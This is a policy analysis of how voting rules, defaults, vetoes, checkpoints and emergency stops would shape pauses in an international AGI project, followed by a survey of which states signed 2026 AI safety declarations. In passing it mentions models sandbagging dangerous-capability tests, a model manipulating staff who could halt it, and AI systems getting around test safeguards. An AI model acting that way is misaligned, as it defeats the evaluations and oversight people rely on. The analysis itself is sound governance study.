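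## What happens when members disagree: continue or stop

The number of governments needed to stop a training run depends on what happens if they can't agree. People who argue that wider membership weakens restraint usually assume that training continues in the meantime, so each added veto lets one more government prevent a pause. People who expect partners to restrain the leading state usually assume that the project can't proceed without the partners' consent, so a new member with a veto could block training instead. Two people may therefore agree about what India wants but disagree about admitting it because they have different treaties in mind.

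Actual proposals also differ on whether work continues or stops when members disagree. Under Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a government could "block or deter" the release of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe, which implies that a company may release a model unless officials act. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans large training runs from the start, and its executive council can change a policy only by consensus, so the ban stays if the United States and China disagree.

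### The months-of-pause example with training halted

In the earlier example, three founders wanted pauses of six, four and two months, and training continued if they failed to agree. Suppose instead that an alarming test result halts training for 12 months unless all members agree to a shorter halt. As before, each veto player accepts any outcome at least as close to its ideal as the default is.

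The founder that wants a six-month halt is six months away from the 12-month default, so it accepts any halt from zero to 12 months. The other two founders want to resume even sooner and accept the same range. The founders can therefore agree on any length in that range, including no halt. A newcomer that wants nine months is only three months from the default, so it rejects anything shorter than six. A newcomer that wants one month accepts any length the founders could agree on.

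| Who joins the three founders | Possible pauses if training continues by default | Possible pauses if training halts for 12 months by default |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Up to 4 months | 0 to 12 months |
| A state that wants 1 month | Up to 2 months | 0 to 12 months |
| A state that wants 9 months | Up to 4 months | 6 to 12 months |

The impatient newcomer halves the longest possible pause if the default is to continue, but has no effect on it if the default is to stop. A project that expected to admit many development-first states could therefore protect its ability to pause by making stopping the default instead of keeping those states out.

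A government could still hold out for concessions such as chips or cheaper access, but doing so would now prolong the halt rather than the training run. That deadlock is much safer, provided nobody outside the project is catching up.

### Unanimous pauses and lone vetoes

If each of n members independently backs a pause with probability p, the chance that all of them back it is p^n. If any member can stop a run and each objects with probability q, the chance that at least one objects is 1 − (1 − q)^n. The table uses p = 0.9 and q = 0.1.

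| Members | All agree to pause | At least one stops the run |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 41% |
| 9 | 39% | 61% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% |

A group of twenty nearly always carries on in the middle column, where every government strongly leans towards pausing, and nearly always stops in the right-hand column, where every government strongly leans towards continuing. With that many vetoes, the default and the voting rule matter more than what most members want.

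These figures assume that governments decide independently. If they always voted alike, the number of members would make no difference, and a unanimous pause would have a 90% chance with either five members or twenty. If they all follow the same scientific advice half the time and each judges alone the other half, enlargement still matters, but much less. A unanimous pause then has a 64% chance with nine members and 51% with twenty, while the chance of a stop by at least one member is 36% with nine and 49% with twenty.

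The strength of the evidence also matters. If alarming results gave each government a 99% chance of backing a pause, twenty governments would all agree 82% of the time. If the results were ambiguous and each had a 70% chance, nine would all agree about 4% of the time and twenty less than 0.1% of the time. A unanimity rule could therefore allow a pause in an obvious emergency but prevent one in nearly every doubtful case.

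### Simple majorities and voting blocs

The default matters much less under simple majority rule. With an odd number of members and no abstentions, there is always a majority for either pausing or continuing. The default then decides only what happens before the vote, although a fast training run may progress a lot in that time.

The effect of adding members depends on how the newcomers vote. If nine founders decide by simple majority and each independently favours a pause with probability 0.7, the pause passes about 90% of the time. If six more states join, a pause needs eight of fifteen votes. It then passes about 64% of the time if each new member favours it with probability 0.3, and about 98% of the time if that probability is 0.8.

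Newcomers can be less cautious than the founders without making a pause less likely to pass. If six join and each has a 0.6 probability of voting for a pause, it still passes about 90% of the time, as it did before they joined. A larger group is less likely to lose a vote because a few members happen to vote against it, and here this offsets the newcomers' weaker support.

Correlated votes can change these results greatly. If the founders always vote together, their nine of the fifteen votes decide the outcome, so a pause passes 70% of the time whoever else joins. If the founders vote independently but the six newcomers vote as a bloc with a 0.3 chance of backing the pause, it passes only about 44% of the time. Even when the newcomers have a 0.8 chance of backing it, voting as a bloc lowers the figure to 84%, from 98% when they vote independently.

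Such blocs have a precedent in UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, which adopted formal bloc voting. Developing countries had pressed for it in the 1960s and 1970s, according to Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026). Whether the newcomers coordinate could matter as much as how optimistic each is about AI.

### The unilateralist's curse

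More safety vetoes also mean more mistaken stops, even if every government is honest and wants the best for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the underlying problem. In its example, twenty technologically advanced nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead and the planet cools. When any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the larger the group, the more likely someone's estimate is to be far too high.

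In their model, each agent estimates an initiative's true value, V, with a random error, and acts if its estimate is above zero. Suppose V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One agent alone wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent goes ahead wrongly is about 50% with four agents, 79% with nine and 97% with twenty.

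For AGI, the obvious case is when many states could each launch a dangerous training run. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the same mathematics applies when any one agent can spoil an initiative. Their example is the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect honest disagreement about what would do most good. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution on Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks.

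The table applies the model to nine members under several rules. If a training run is actually worth doing (V = +1) and any one member can stop it, at least one will wrongly do so 79% of the time.

| Who can stop the run | A harmful run (V = −1) goes ahead | A worthwhile run (V = +1) stops |
|---|---|---|
| Any one member | Almost never | 79% |
| Any three members | Less than 0.01% | 16% |
| Any five members | 0.7% | 0.7% |
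| Only all nine together | 79% | Almost never |

The majority rule does well because independent errors tend to cancel out, a result known as Condorcet's jury theorem. It may still not be the best rule here, because letting a harmful run through is worse than stopping a good one. Members can usually restart a run they stopped by mistake, but they may be unable to recover from a disaster. Suppose harmful and worthwhile runs are equally common, and letting a harmful one through is 100 times as bad as stopping a good one. A lone veto and a majority vote then have about the same expected loss, and letting any three members stop the run reduces that loss by more than three quarters.

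The number of objectors needed to stop a run would have to rise with the membership, though. If the project grew to twenty members and any three could still stop a run, the chance of stopping a worthwhile one would rise from 16% to 64%.

The very low figures in the table hold only if members make mistakes independently. Nine governments that relied on the same tests could all make the same mistake. For example, a model might deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. If the shared tests missed this one time in twenty, a harmful run could get past every member about that often under any voting rule. New members would reduce this risk only if they brought their own evaluators or different evidence.

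Members can weaken the curse without giving up their vetoes. They can share their evidence, and they can remember that a lone veto changes the result only when everyone else has approved, which is a sign that the objector may be mistaken. In one version of the model, in which the initiative is as likely to be good as bad, four agents who could each launch it should act only if they estimate its value at 1 or more. By the same reasoning, a government with a safety veto should ignore mild doubts. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues, against people who treat the curse as a general flaw of collective action, that agents who know they are fallible will act more cautiously.

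Another remedy is to let the group decide, or even a single member. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, show that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, because only one judgement would count. But a lone dissenter is sometimes right. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends acting without the group's consent, partly because Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to conform. Governments that had just spent a trillion dollars on a training run might all have the same reason to misjudge it, and a member that held out against the others would then be very useful.

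### Checkpoints and automatic triggers

A project can halt by default without giving every government a permanent veto, for example by dividing development into stages and requiring approval before each. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out such a plan for a project run by the US government. A supermajority of a board of technical experts would have to approve the next step before the main training run, after it, before the project used the model internally, and whenever the model was to gain access to more systems or data.

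At each checkpoint, the technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the system is safe in a particular setting. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue. If the evidence were inconclusive, the project would wait. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks convincing safety cases for very advanced models may not be possible by the time such models can be trained, and concludes that pauses are likely.

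If governments replaced the experts on that board, a new member that prioritized development could not force a decision alone, but its vote to proceed could help approve a weak safety case. The risk would depend largely on who judged the evidence and how high they set the standard.

It also matters what happens when reviewers don't reply. Scher and colleagues' treaty requires written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for medium-sized training runs. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, lets a similar run go ahead if the international agency has not replied within 30 days. The agency can extend that period as often as it likes, but it has to act each time. Overworked reviewers would therefore delay training under the first treaty but let it proceed by default under the second.

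Physical controls can make a default harder to ignore. Forethought suggests that, if technically possible, nobody should be able to decrypt the finished model's weights unless two-thirds of the founding members agree. With nine founders, the weights would stay locked until six agreed.

With automatic triggers, members agree in advance that a certain test result will halt development, so nobody has to assemble a majority during a crisis. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends such "tripwire" capabilities, with lower thresholds for reporting a capability than for stopping work, so that leaders get some warning. She also notes that AI companies have often defined their own thresholds vaguely. A vague trigger defeats its purpose because members will disagree about whether the model has crossed it.

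If a clear trigger determines when the project must stop, the number of members matters mainly when they write or revise the rule. A state that wants growth may find it easier to accept a limit before it knows which training run the limit will stop. But it may hold out for a threshold so high that no model reaches it in time.

### Pauses and permissions that expire

Expiry dates can help either side, depending on what expires. If a pause lapses unless members renew it, training soon resumes by default, whereas training stops by default if the permission to train lapses.

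Both treaty drafts let the head of the agency change a computing threshold immediately, for 30 days, when waiting would pose a security risk. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, a council of 15 states then seeks consensus for up to 24 hours and decides by majority if it can't reach one. In Scher and colleagues' version, every council member must consent to keep the change, so the United States, China or any state that joined the council later could let a tightened threshold lapse by refusing. Each new council member would therefore make the original ban harder to lift or tighten.

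The same treaty lets the technical body pause a worrying run until it considers the run safe. But each council member can veto the technical body's decisions, apparently including a pause, so a larger council would have more governments able to cancel one.

Each renewal vote also gives opponents another chance to end a pause. Suppose an emergency pause lasts 30 days and needs a majority vote for each further 30 days, so it must survive three votes to last 120 days. If nine founders each vote to extend it with probability 0.7, and all votes are independent, the pause lasts 120 days 73% of the time. Adding six members who each vote to extend it with probability 0.3 lowers that to 26%. Governments would probably repeat most of their earlier votes, so the true drop would be smaller.

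Anthropic has adopted a pause that begins and ends without a vote. Under this rule, which Parekh (2026) describes in *AI*, a new frontier model must wait 14 days before it can help improve the next one. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but proposes a legally required wait of this kind, which Parekh gives as 60 to 90 days. A joint project could adopt the same rule, and new members could not block any particular wait. But the wait would end on schedule even if tests during it found something alarming, unless another rule extended it.

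Permission to train could also expire. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips that would have a secure processor and follow an agreed set of rules. These rules would expire after a limited time, and the chips would then revert to a baseline set of rules. If the baseline were strict, governments that wanted large training runs would have to keep persuading the others to renew permission. Rival governments would have to trust the chips' security, and Aarne and Petrie think many existing commercial designs would fall short.

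Time limits can also loosen a voting rule gradually. Under Intelsat's interim agreement, important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5%, which the Americans could get without Europe. In an AGI project, a rule like that could end a mistaken veto, but it could also let a powerful member wait out a justified one.

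### Emergency stops with a later review

A safety veto is most valuable when there is no time for a vote, and most harmful when a single member can use it indefinitely. An emergency stop that the other members must soon review lets one member act quickly without being able to block the project indefinitely.

Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run. The request would go to one designated person, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. Staff might have to justify the halt to the internal safety teams within an hour, and the board and a senior official would be told of any credible threat within several more hours. Toyota has long used a similar system, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop the line if they suspect a defect.

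A hostile insider could sabotage the project by inventing a danger, so Hastings-Woodhouse would require senior approval for any halt longer than about an hour. In an international project, a government might have the same motive, especially if it were falling behind, so limiting the length and number of stops would matter even more.

Wider membership is much easier to combine with a safety veto when the veto is temporary. Suppose each of twenty governments may halt a 90-day run once, for up to three days, and each mistakenly does so with probability 0.1. The chance of at least one mistaken stop is 88%, but the expected number is two, which would delay the run by at most six days on average. With indefinite vetoes, the same mistakes could end the run.

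If training resumes after the three days unless members vote to extend the halt, a majority that puts development first can end the halt by doing nothing. The alternative is to keep training halted until members vote to resume, but then one government's alarm can cause a long pause. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan seems to use the first default early on, when a halt needs increasingly senior approval to continue, and the second once the matter reaches the board, when resuming requires a safety case and possibly a supermajority. That is a reasonable compromise if the early reviewers are willing to escalate warnings they only half believe.

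A joint project would do best to settle what happens when members disagree before it admits many new members, because states with vetoes could block a later change to the default, whether it added checkpoints or removed them. However, some development-first governments may refuse to join a project that stops whenever its members disagree, and any that could build AGI themselves would then remain outside the project's limits.

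## How vote shares and supermajorities change the effect of new members

In the examples so far, every government had one vote or one veto. Intelsat for AGI would instead give governments votes in proportion to their equity. William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, set out the plan in January 2026 with a plain-English draft treaty. A newcomer's effect on safety would then depend on how many shares it buys, who else may vote, and which decisions need more than a simple majority.

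### How Intelsat for AGI divides the votes

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the eight other founders would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", which have stopped training frontier models outside the project. Half of that 10% would be divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be sold in stages. Companies and individuals could buy some of it, but only countries could vote.

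Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. In MacAskill's summary, they also need the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but the draft treaty does not include this condition.

The table applies the two-thirds rule to different sets of voters. It assumes that the eight allied founders hold equal shares of about 1.9%, that none of the 10% goes to founders, and that the total includes only votes that a government can cast.

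| Shares that carry votes | Total votes | Two-thirds | Votes the US needs from others | Can the non-founders block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equity | 100 | 66.7 | 14.7 | Yes, with one allied founder |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 90 | 60 | 8 | Yes, with four allied founders |
| All except the 23% for sale, because companies buy it or nobody does | 77 | 51.3 | None | No |
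| Founders' shares only | 67 | 44.7 | None | No |

If all the equity counts in the vote, the founders together have 67 of the 100 votes, a third of a vote more than the two-thirds majority they need. The other states have 33, just too few to block a decision on their own.

The second row may be closer to the plan. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit that only members get, so a country that took its free shares without joining probably could not vote them. Those votes would be tiny anyway. If 195 countries shared the 10%, Rwanda would have about 0.03% of the votes and India about 0.9%. All the African countries together would have about 2.3%, slightly more than one allied founder.

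### Who could stop a release

Under the draft treaty, deploying a model and releasing its weights are both major decisions. If only the founders held votes, the United States would have 52 of 67, or 78%, and could approve either one without any other member's vote. It would lose that power once the other governments held more than 26 votes between them. The allied founders have 15, so later members would need more than 11. Wider ownership can make a release harder, but only if governments buy the shares. If companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would still control every major decision.

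With the summary's extra condition, the United States would need five allies from the start. Those six founders would have about 61 votes, which is enough until the non-founders have more than 25. If all the equity voted, the six would need about five more votes, from the other three founders or from newcomers. So under either version, new voting members can make a release harder, but not easier than it was among the founders alone.

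That result depends on leaving unsold and non-voting shares out of the total. If the rule meant two-thirds of all equity, the founders would need 66.7 of their own 67 votes, so every ally would have to approve a release until someone else joined. Each newcomer would give the United States another possible partner. A Gulf state that bought 15%, for about $150 billion if the project cost $1 trillion, could provide all the extra votes that the United States needed. The two of them could then release a model over the objections of all eight allies under the draft treaty, while the summary's rule would still require five allies to agree. A project that wanted its original partners to restrain the leading state should therefore keep the condition about founders and specify which shares count.

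### Decisions that newcomers could and could not affect

Forethought's list of major decisions leaves out pauses, so neither India's optimism nor Brazil's caution would change the result of a vote on one. The same is probably true of tightening the 10^27 FLOP threshold, because the treaty lets the project change that number over time and does not list such changes as major. But the list does include amendments to the treaty, so members might argue about which rule applied.

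New members could influence pauses indirectly through the project's responsible scaling policy, which sets the safety conditions for developing more capable models and needs a two-thirds majority. If the founders adopted the policy before selling shares, states that put development first could not weaken it at the start, but under the draft treaty the United States could write it alone. If the founders waited until other governments held enough shares that the United States needed partners, those partners might ask for looser conditions.

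Enforcing the project's agreements and deciding whether a non-member is in good standing also take a two-thirds vote. If all the equity voted, the non-founders and one founder could therefore block action against a government that had broken the ban on outside training. They could also block a decision to keep out a state that is willing to pay and follow the rules, because that is another major decision. The same votes that make a reckless release harder could therefore weaken the ban and make further enlargement easier.

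The physical controls would stay with the founders, so any four of them could keep the model's weights encrypted no matter how the other states voted. MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches and suggests a milder version, in which each founder could destroy only its own chips. An ally could then stop its part of a training run, but perhaps not the whole run.

China could join later, but even if it bought all the shares on sale, it would have only about a quarter of the votes, too few for a veto. Aarne and Petrie examine a similar rule for updating the restrictions built into AI chips. They expect any major state to want enough votes to block a change alone, because the others could otherwise combine against it, for example by slowing down a type of chip used mainly by that state. States might accept fewer votes if they were unsure which of them would be outvoted.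 China would have little reason to be unsure in a project where the United States and its allies held two-thirds of the votes.

### Measuring the power to act

Vote shares can be misleading, so political scientists measure how often a vote changes the outcome. Życzkowski and Słomczyński explain two common measures in *Voting in the European Union* (2004). Both measures treat every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely.

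Coleman's power of a collectivity to act is the share of all possible combinations of yes and no votes in which the proposal passes. *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) describes it as the ease of reaching a decision. The absolute Banzhaf index is the probability that a given member's vote decides the result. Analysts often rescale it so that the members' scores add to 100%.

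The first Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community shows how a seat can carry no voting power. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 votes. Życzkowski and Słomczyński calculate that it would pass in 14 of the 64 possible combinations, so Coleman's measure was about 22%. Luxembourg's Banzhaf index was zero because all the other countries had even numbers of votes, so its single vote could never raise a losing total to 12.

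Intelsat for AGI includes a draft treaty with a two-thirds voting rule. Suppose that the United States, the eight allied founders and all other states form three blocs, and that all equity is voted. If each bloc votes for or against a proposal, there are eight possible combinations. The proposal passes in three of them, when the United States votes for it with the allies, the other states, or both. The table compares this with a project in which only the founders vote.

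| | Vote share, founders only | Chance of deciding, founders only | Vote share, all equity | Chance of deciding, all equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 78% | 100% | 52% | 75% |
| Eight allied founders | 22% | 0% | 15% | 25% |
| All other states | none | none | 33% | 25% |

Coleman's measure falls from 50% to 37.5%, so major decisions become harder to pass. This protects against a hasty release, but it would also hinder any safety measure that needed two-thirds of the vote. The allies gain power even though their share of the votes shrinks, because the United States can no longer act alone. *Power and size* (Brams and Affuso, 1976) calls this the paradox of new members and identifies real cases in the American Electoral College and the European Council of Ministers.

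The allies' gain depends on their voting together. If each of the eight decides separately while the non-founders remain a bloc, each ally has only a 0.2% chance of deciding the result. The non-founders' chance rises to almost 50%, nearly equal to the United States', because without them the United States would need all eight allies. Brazil and Saudi Arabia would probably disagree often enough to break up such a bloc, which would make the allies' votes more valuable again.

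The two measures are useful mainly for finding members whose votes can't matter under a proposed rule, and for checking who gains when the rule or the membership changes. Neither predicts how governments would vote, because a state that is decisive in theory may agree with the United States every time.

### What the original Intelsat did with its newcomers

The original Intelsat treated new members in two very different ways. Its 1964 interim agreement, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), gave each participant votes equal to its share of the costs. Fourteen kinds of decision required another 12.5% on top of the American votes.

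The United States began with about 60% of the votes, according to Forethought. Members that joined later could hold up to 17% in total, and the original members' shares shrank to make room. Once the newcomers held 12.5%, the United States could in principle have passed an important measure with their votes and none from Europe. Because the required margin stayed the same as the organisation grew, new members gave the United States more possible partners. In practice, members settled most matters unanimously, so this may have had little effect.

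The permanent agreement took more power from the United States. Under its voting rules, which Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces in *Article IX*, no governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. A substantive decision needed either four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, regardless of their share of the votes.

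With twenty governors, seventeen could overrule the United States, the largest member, so it could block a decision only if three other governors also voted against it. Small members also gained representation, since five or more from the same region could share a governor even if they had invested very little.

An AGI project with these rules would give new members real influence over pauses. The United States could not order a pause alone, and it could not block one that seventeen of the twenty governors wanted. Development-first states could decide the outcome in both cases.

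MacAskill also describes the proposed treaty as interim, with members to agree on permanent terms within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's partners waited about nine years for better terms. A similar wait in an AGI project could leave the United States in control of pauses until after AGI existed, when the most important chances to pause might have passed.

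### One vote for each state

CERN, the World Health Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency all give each member one vote, according to Forethought. Under this rule, the number of newcomers matters much more than their wealth. Suppose a project with nine founders requires a two-thirds vote. Five newcomers could block a decision without any founder's help, and eighteen could pass one over all nine founders' objections. With a simple majority, ten would be enough to pass one.

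Decisions also get harder to reach as membership grows. If every state is equally likely to vote yes or no, a two-thirds majority supports a proposal about 25% of the time with nine members, 12% with eighteen and 5% with thirty. If training continued by default, a large project would rarely stop it unless most governments were clearly worried.

This system gives development-first states more power than any other design here, and it may drive away the state whose training runs most need restraint. Powerful countries expected to be outvoted in the UN General Assembly, so they made sure its resolutions would not be binding. Forethought also reports that the United States stayed out of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, after failing to get weighted voting. MAGIC, which would be open to every nation, would have to face this problem early.

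Forethought's review cites a prediction by the legal scholars Eric Posner and Alan Sykes that groups with more varied members will require larger majorities. For instance, founders of an AGI project that expected to admit Gulf monarchies and African democracies might ask for a three-quarters majority instead of two-thirds, to protect themselves from newcomers. In the equity scheme, that would let the 33 votes outside the founding group block a major decision without any founder's support.

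### Separate majorities for separate groups

A project can also prevent one kind of state from outvoting another by counting their votes separately, as the Montreal Protocol does for some decisions on ozone-damaging chemicals. The International Seabed Authority's council has separate groups for large mineral consumers, mining investors, exporters and developing countries. As Forethought describes it, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of the whole council and at least a tie in every group, so three of the four investors can stop a proposal that all the other members support.

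An AGI project could put the states with frontier data centres in one group and states with little computing in another. If Kenya then joined the project, it would enter an existing group and no new veto would be created. But each group could block a pause as well as a release, so the outcome of a disagreement between them would still depend on the default. This design would be safest if a release needed both groups' approval and either group could order a temporary halt.

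A decision may also have to pass two tests, one based on vote shares and one on the number of states. The permanent *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (United Nations, 1981) could take effect only after two-thirds of the interim members, holding two-thirds of the shares, had accepted it. The similar test for major decisions in MacAskill's summary counts only the founders. If it counted all members, a group of small newcomers could hold up a release without buying many shares.

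### Members without votes, or with votes later

Some states might accept a role in discussions without a vote. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues lets its executive council invite other parties to take part in debates and share sensitive information with them. These guests could point out a flaw in a safety test but could not prevent a pause. Only council members pay for the regular budget, so other parties would not pay for decisions they had no power over.

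This arrangement keeps the number of vetoes small while extending the ban to more countries. But the voting members can ignore good advice. India or the Emirates may also be hard to persuade, because they have enough money and computing power to ask for more. The original Intelsat used speaking rights without a vote only as a short step toward membership. Governments that had signed the agreement but not yet approved it could send non-voting observers, who were allowed to speak, for up to nine months.

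A joint AGI project could make this a longer trial period and let new members vote only once they meet safety conditions. Scher and colleagues propose giving each party 120 days to move its large clusters of AI chips into declared facilities and register them, with updates at least every 90 days. A project could withhold voting rights until inspectors had confirmed a similar register. It might also require the applicant to accept outside evaluators and the existing limits on training.

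Such conditions would keep out governments that wanted a vote but would not obey the rules. Meeting them would be much weaker evidence of how a government would vote later. A country can declare every chip it owns and still oppose a pause that delays better software for its hospitals. A new government could also change the country's position after the country had earned its vote.

An AGI project could suspend the voting rights of members that break their promises, but not of members that merely hold unwelcome opinions. Under the interim Intelsat agreement, a participant whose payment was three months late lost its rights until it paid, and if it still had not paid after at least three more months, the committee could treat it as having withdrawn. The project could likewise suspend the voting rights of a member that refused an inspection. The penalty would have to be automatic, because a vote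 on enforcement would give the member's allies a chance to block it.

### Leaving the decision to a technical board

If governments gave safety decisions to experts, the number of member states would matter less. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian expert board for a US project. The board would judge only whether training or using a model was technically safe, and politicians would decide what to do about foreign rivals. A simple majority, instead of a supermajority, could settle reversible matters such as approving a new test.

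On a board of five that needed four votes to resume training, two worried experts could keep training halted however many member states the project had. Governments would instead compete over who sat on the board. The American board that oversees the safety of nuclear weapons facilities, one of Hastings-Woodhouse's models, allows no more than three of its five members to come from the same political party. An international version could limit the seats for any one country or group of countries.

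It would also need a test of expertise, but the members might disagree about what counts as expertise. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. She therefore wants board members who understand those risks, and warns against relying on machine learning publications as the test. Development-first governments might reasonably complain that choosing only people who already worry about catastrophe would decide many cases in advance.

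Delegation works only if governments can't easily overrule the experts. Under the agreement by Scher and colleagues, any single council member could overrule them. The World Trade Organization has used the opposite rule for trade disputes. Forethought explains that a ruling takes effect automatically unless all members agree to reject it.

If an AGI project applied that rule to pauses, each additional member would make a pause harder to overturn, because one more government would have to agree to resume. The project could then admit many optimistic states without weakening its power to stop, though it would need another way to end a pause the experts ordered by mistake.

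## Whether development-first states oppose restraint at the frontier

Voting rules matter much less if the states that join later would vote as the founders do. The case against admitting them assumes that a government focused on growth would vote to continue development. No such government has voted on pausing a frontier training run. The closest evidence is what these governments said and signed, mostly in 2026, when they had several chances to support or oppose calls for a slowdown.

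### India's answer to the calls for a slowdown

India gave the plainest official answer. Its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology said the country had no reason to pause AI research because it was not at the frontier, according to Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026). Much Indian work goes into applications and models for domestic use. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts similarly described wider adoption and managing its consequences as India's more immediate concern.

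The ministry was talking about India's own research, and its reason for continuing does not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic, so its statement does not show that India would oppose a pause at those companies. A government that reasons this way could vote to halt a frontier run in an American data centre if the decision did not affect its own projects. It could also abstain, or vote against the halt because it wanted the resulting model. The ministry did not dismiss the safety concerns, and officials told Business Standard that they were tightening the rules on how soon, and in what detail, organisations must report AI-related security incidents.

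Whether a limit on training would affect India depends on how high it is set. By July the government had allocated 9.3 million hours of computing on AI chips. If each chip did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, the total would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. That is just over 1% of the 10^27 at which Forethought's draft treaty would require approval, so India could put the whole allocation into one model without needing approval. Under MIRI's proposed ban on training above 10^24, a single project that used 8% of the hours would break the limit. The national programme is supporting 20 home-grown models, 12 of them large language models, which gives India a strong reason to oppose a limit as low as MIRI's. These projects give it little reason to oppose a pause that affects only runs above Forethought's threshold.

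That could change within a few years. A single gigawatt of the data centres announced for India could power about 700,000 H100-class chips, which could perform 10^27 operations in about six weeks. A government that says it is not at the frontier may view pauses differently once it has the means to get there.

### Declarations about growth and access

The New Delhi Declaration, which closed India's AI summit in February, contains nothing that would stop a training run, so its long list of supporters doesn't show how any of them would vote on a pause.

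China hosted a similar gathering in Shanghai in July. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), published by the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, lists innovation first among its recommendations and calls it "the core driving force behind AI development". It also calls for a balance between development and security, and for urgent action on the uneven distribution of resources and power so that countries of the Global South benefit equally. But the chair issued the statement, and the governments that attended did not sign it. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan attended, and two months later he signed a much more cautious text.

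The leaders of BRICS, the group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, issued their own declaration in September. MK complained that the group had missed the AI labs' warning about slowing down. But two BRICS members, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, signed the same cautious text as Tokayev that month. A government can evidently belong to a bloc that talks mostly about development and still ask for more control of frontier AI.

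### Who signed the Call for Control

That text was *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published on 21 September. President Alexander Stubb had drawn it up with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre. It cites recent cases of AI systems getting around test safeguards and breaking into real computer systems, and it makes three requests:

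- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including compulsory testing before deployment and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

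The signers of the Call did not ask for a pause. The closest they came was the idea of convening states when a threshold was reached. Those states would still have to decide what to do, and training would continue while they talked unless they had agreed otherwise beforehand. Compulsory testing could also lead to a decision to restrain development, but only if somebody had the power to hold back a model that failed, and the Call does not specify who would have it.

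The leaders also wanted to strengthen oversight without widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits. This makes the Call much easier for a development-first state to sign. It also makes the signature harder to interpret, because a government may have signed mainly for the promise of access.

The Call had 22 signers from 20 countries at its launch, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). One was Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission. Thirteen of the countries were European states, Canada or Australia. The other seven were Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. They include three of Cai and Guan's four types, so the Call attracted governments with quite different aims for AI.

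The United States, China, India, Brazil and Indonesia were not among the first signers. The Call stayed open to other leaders, and a day later Stanciuc put the number of countries at 21.

A missing name does not always mean a refusal. France, Japan and the United Kingdom were not among the first signers either, and all three signed a declaration on AI safety seven weeks later. Brazil's president asked the UN General Assembly to regulate AI in the same week that the Call appeared without Brazil's name. Leaders may stay off a list because they dislike the text, prefer another forum, or were not brought to agreement in time.

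### Who signed in Paris

The later declaration came out of a meeting that President Emmanuel Macron hosted on 9 November. The first version, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch version adds verification to that list.

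The Paris text goes a little further on restraint than the Call. Developers commit to building mechanisms that can shut a model down "including during training and internal use", and pauses are among the examples. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. This commits them to being able to stop a run, but not to stopping at any particular point. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the declaration sets no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

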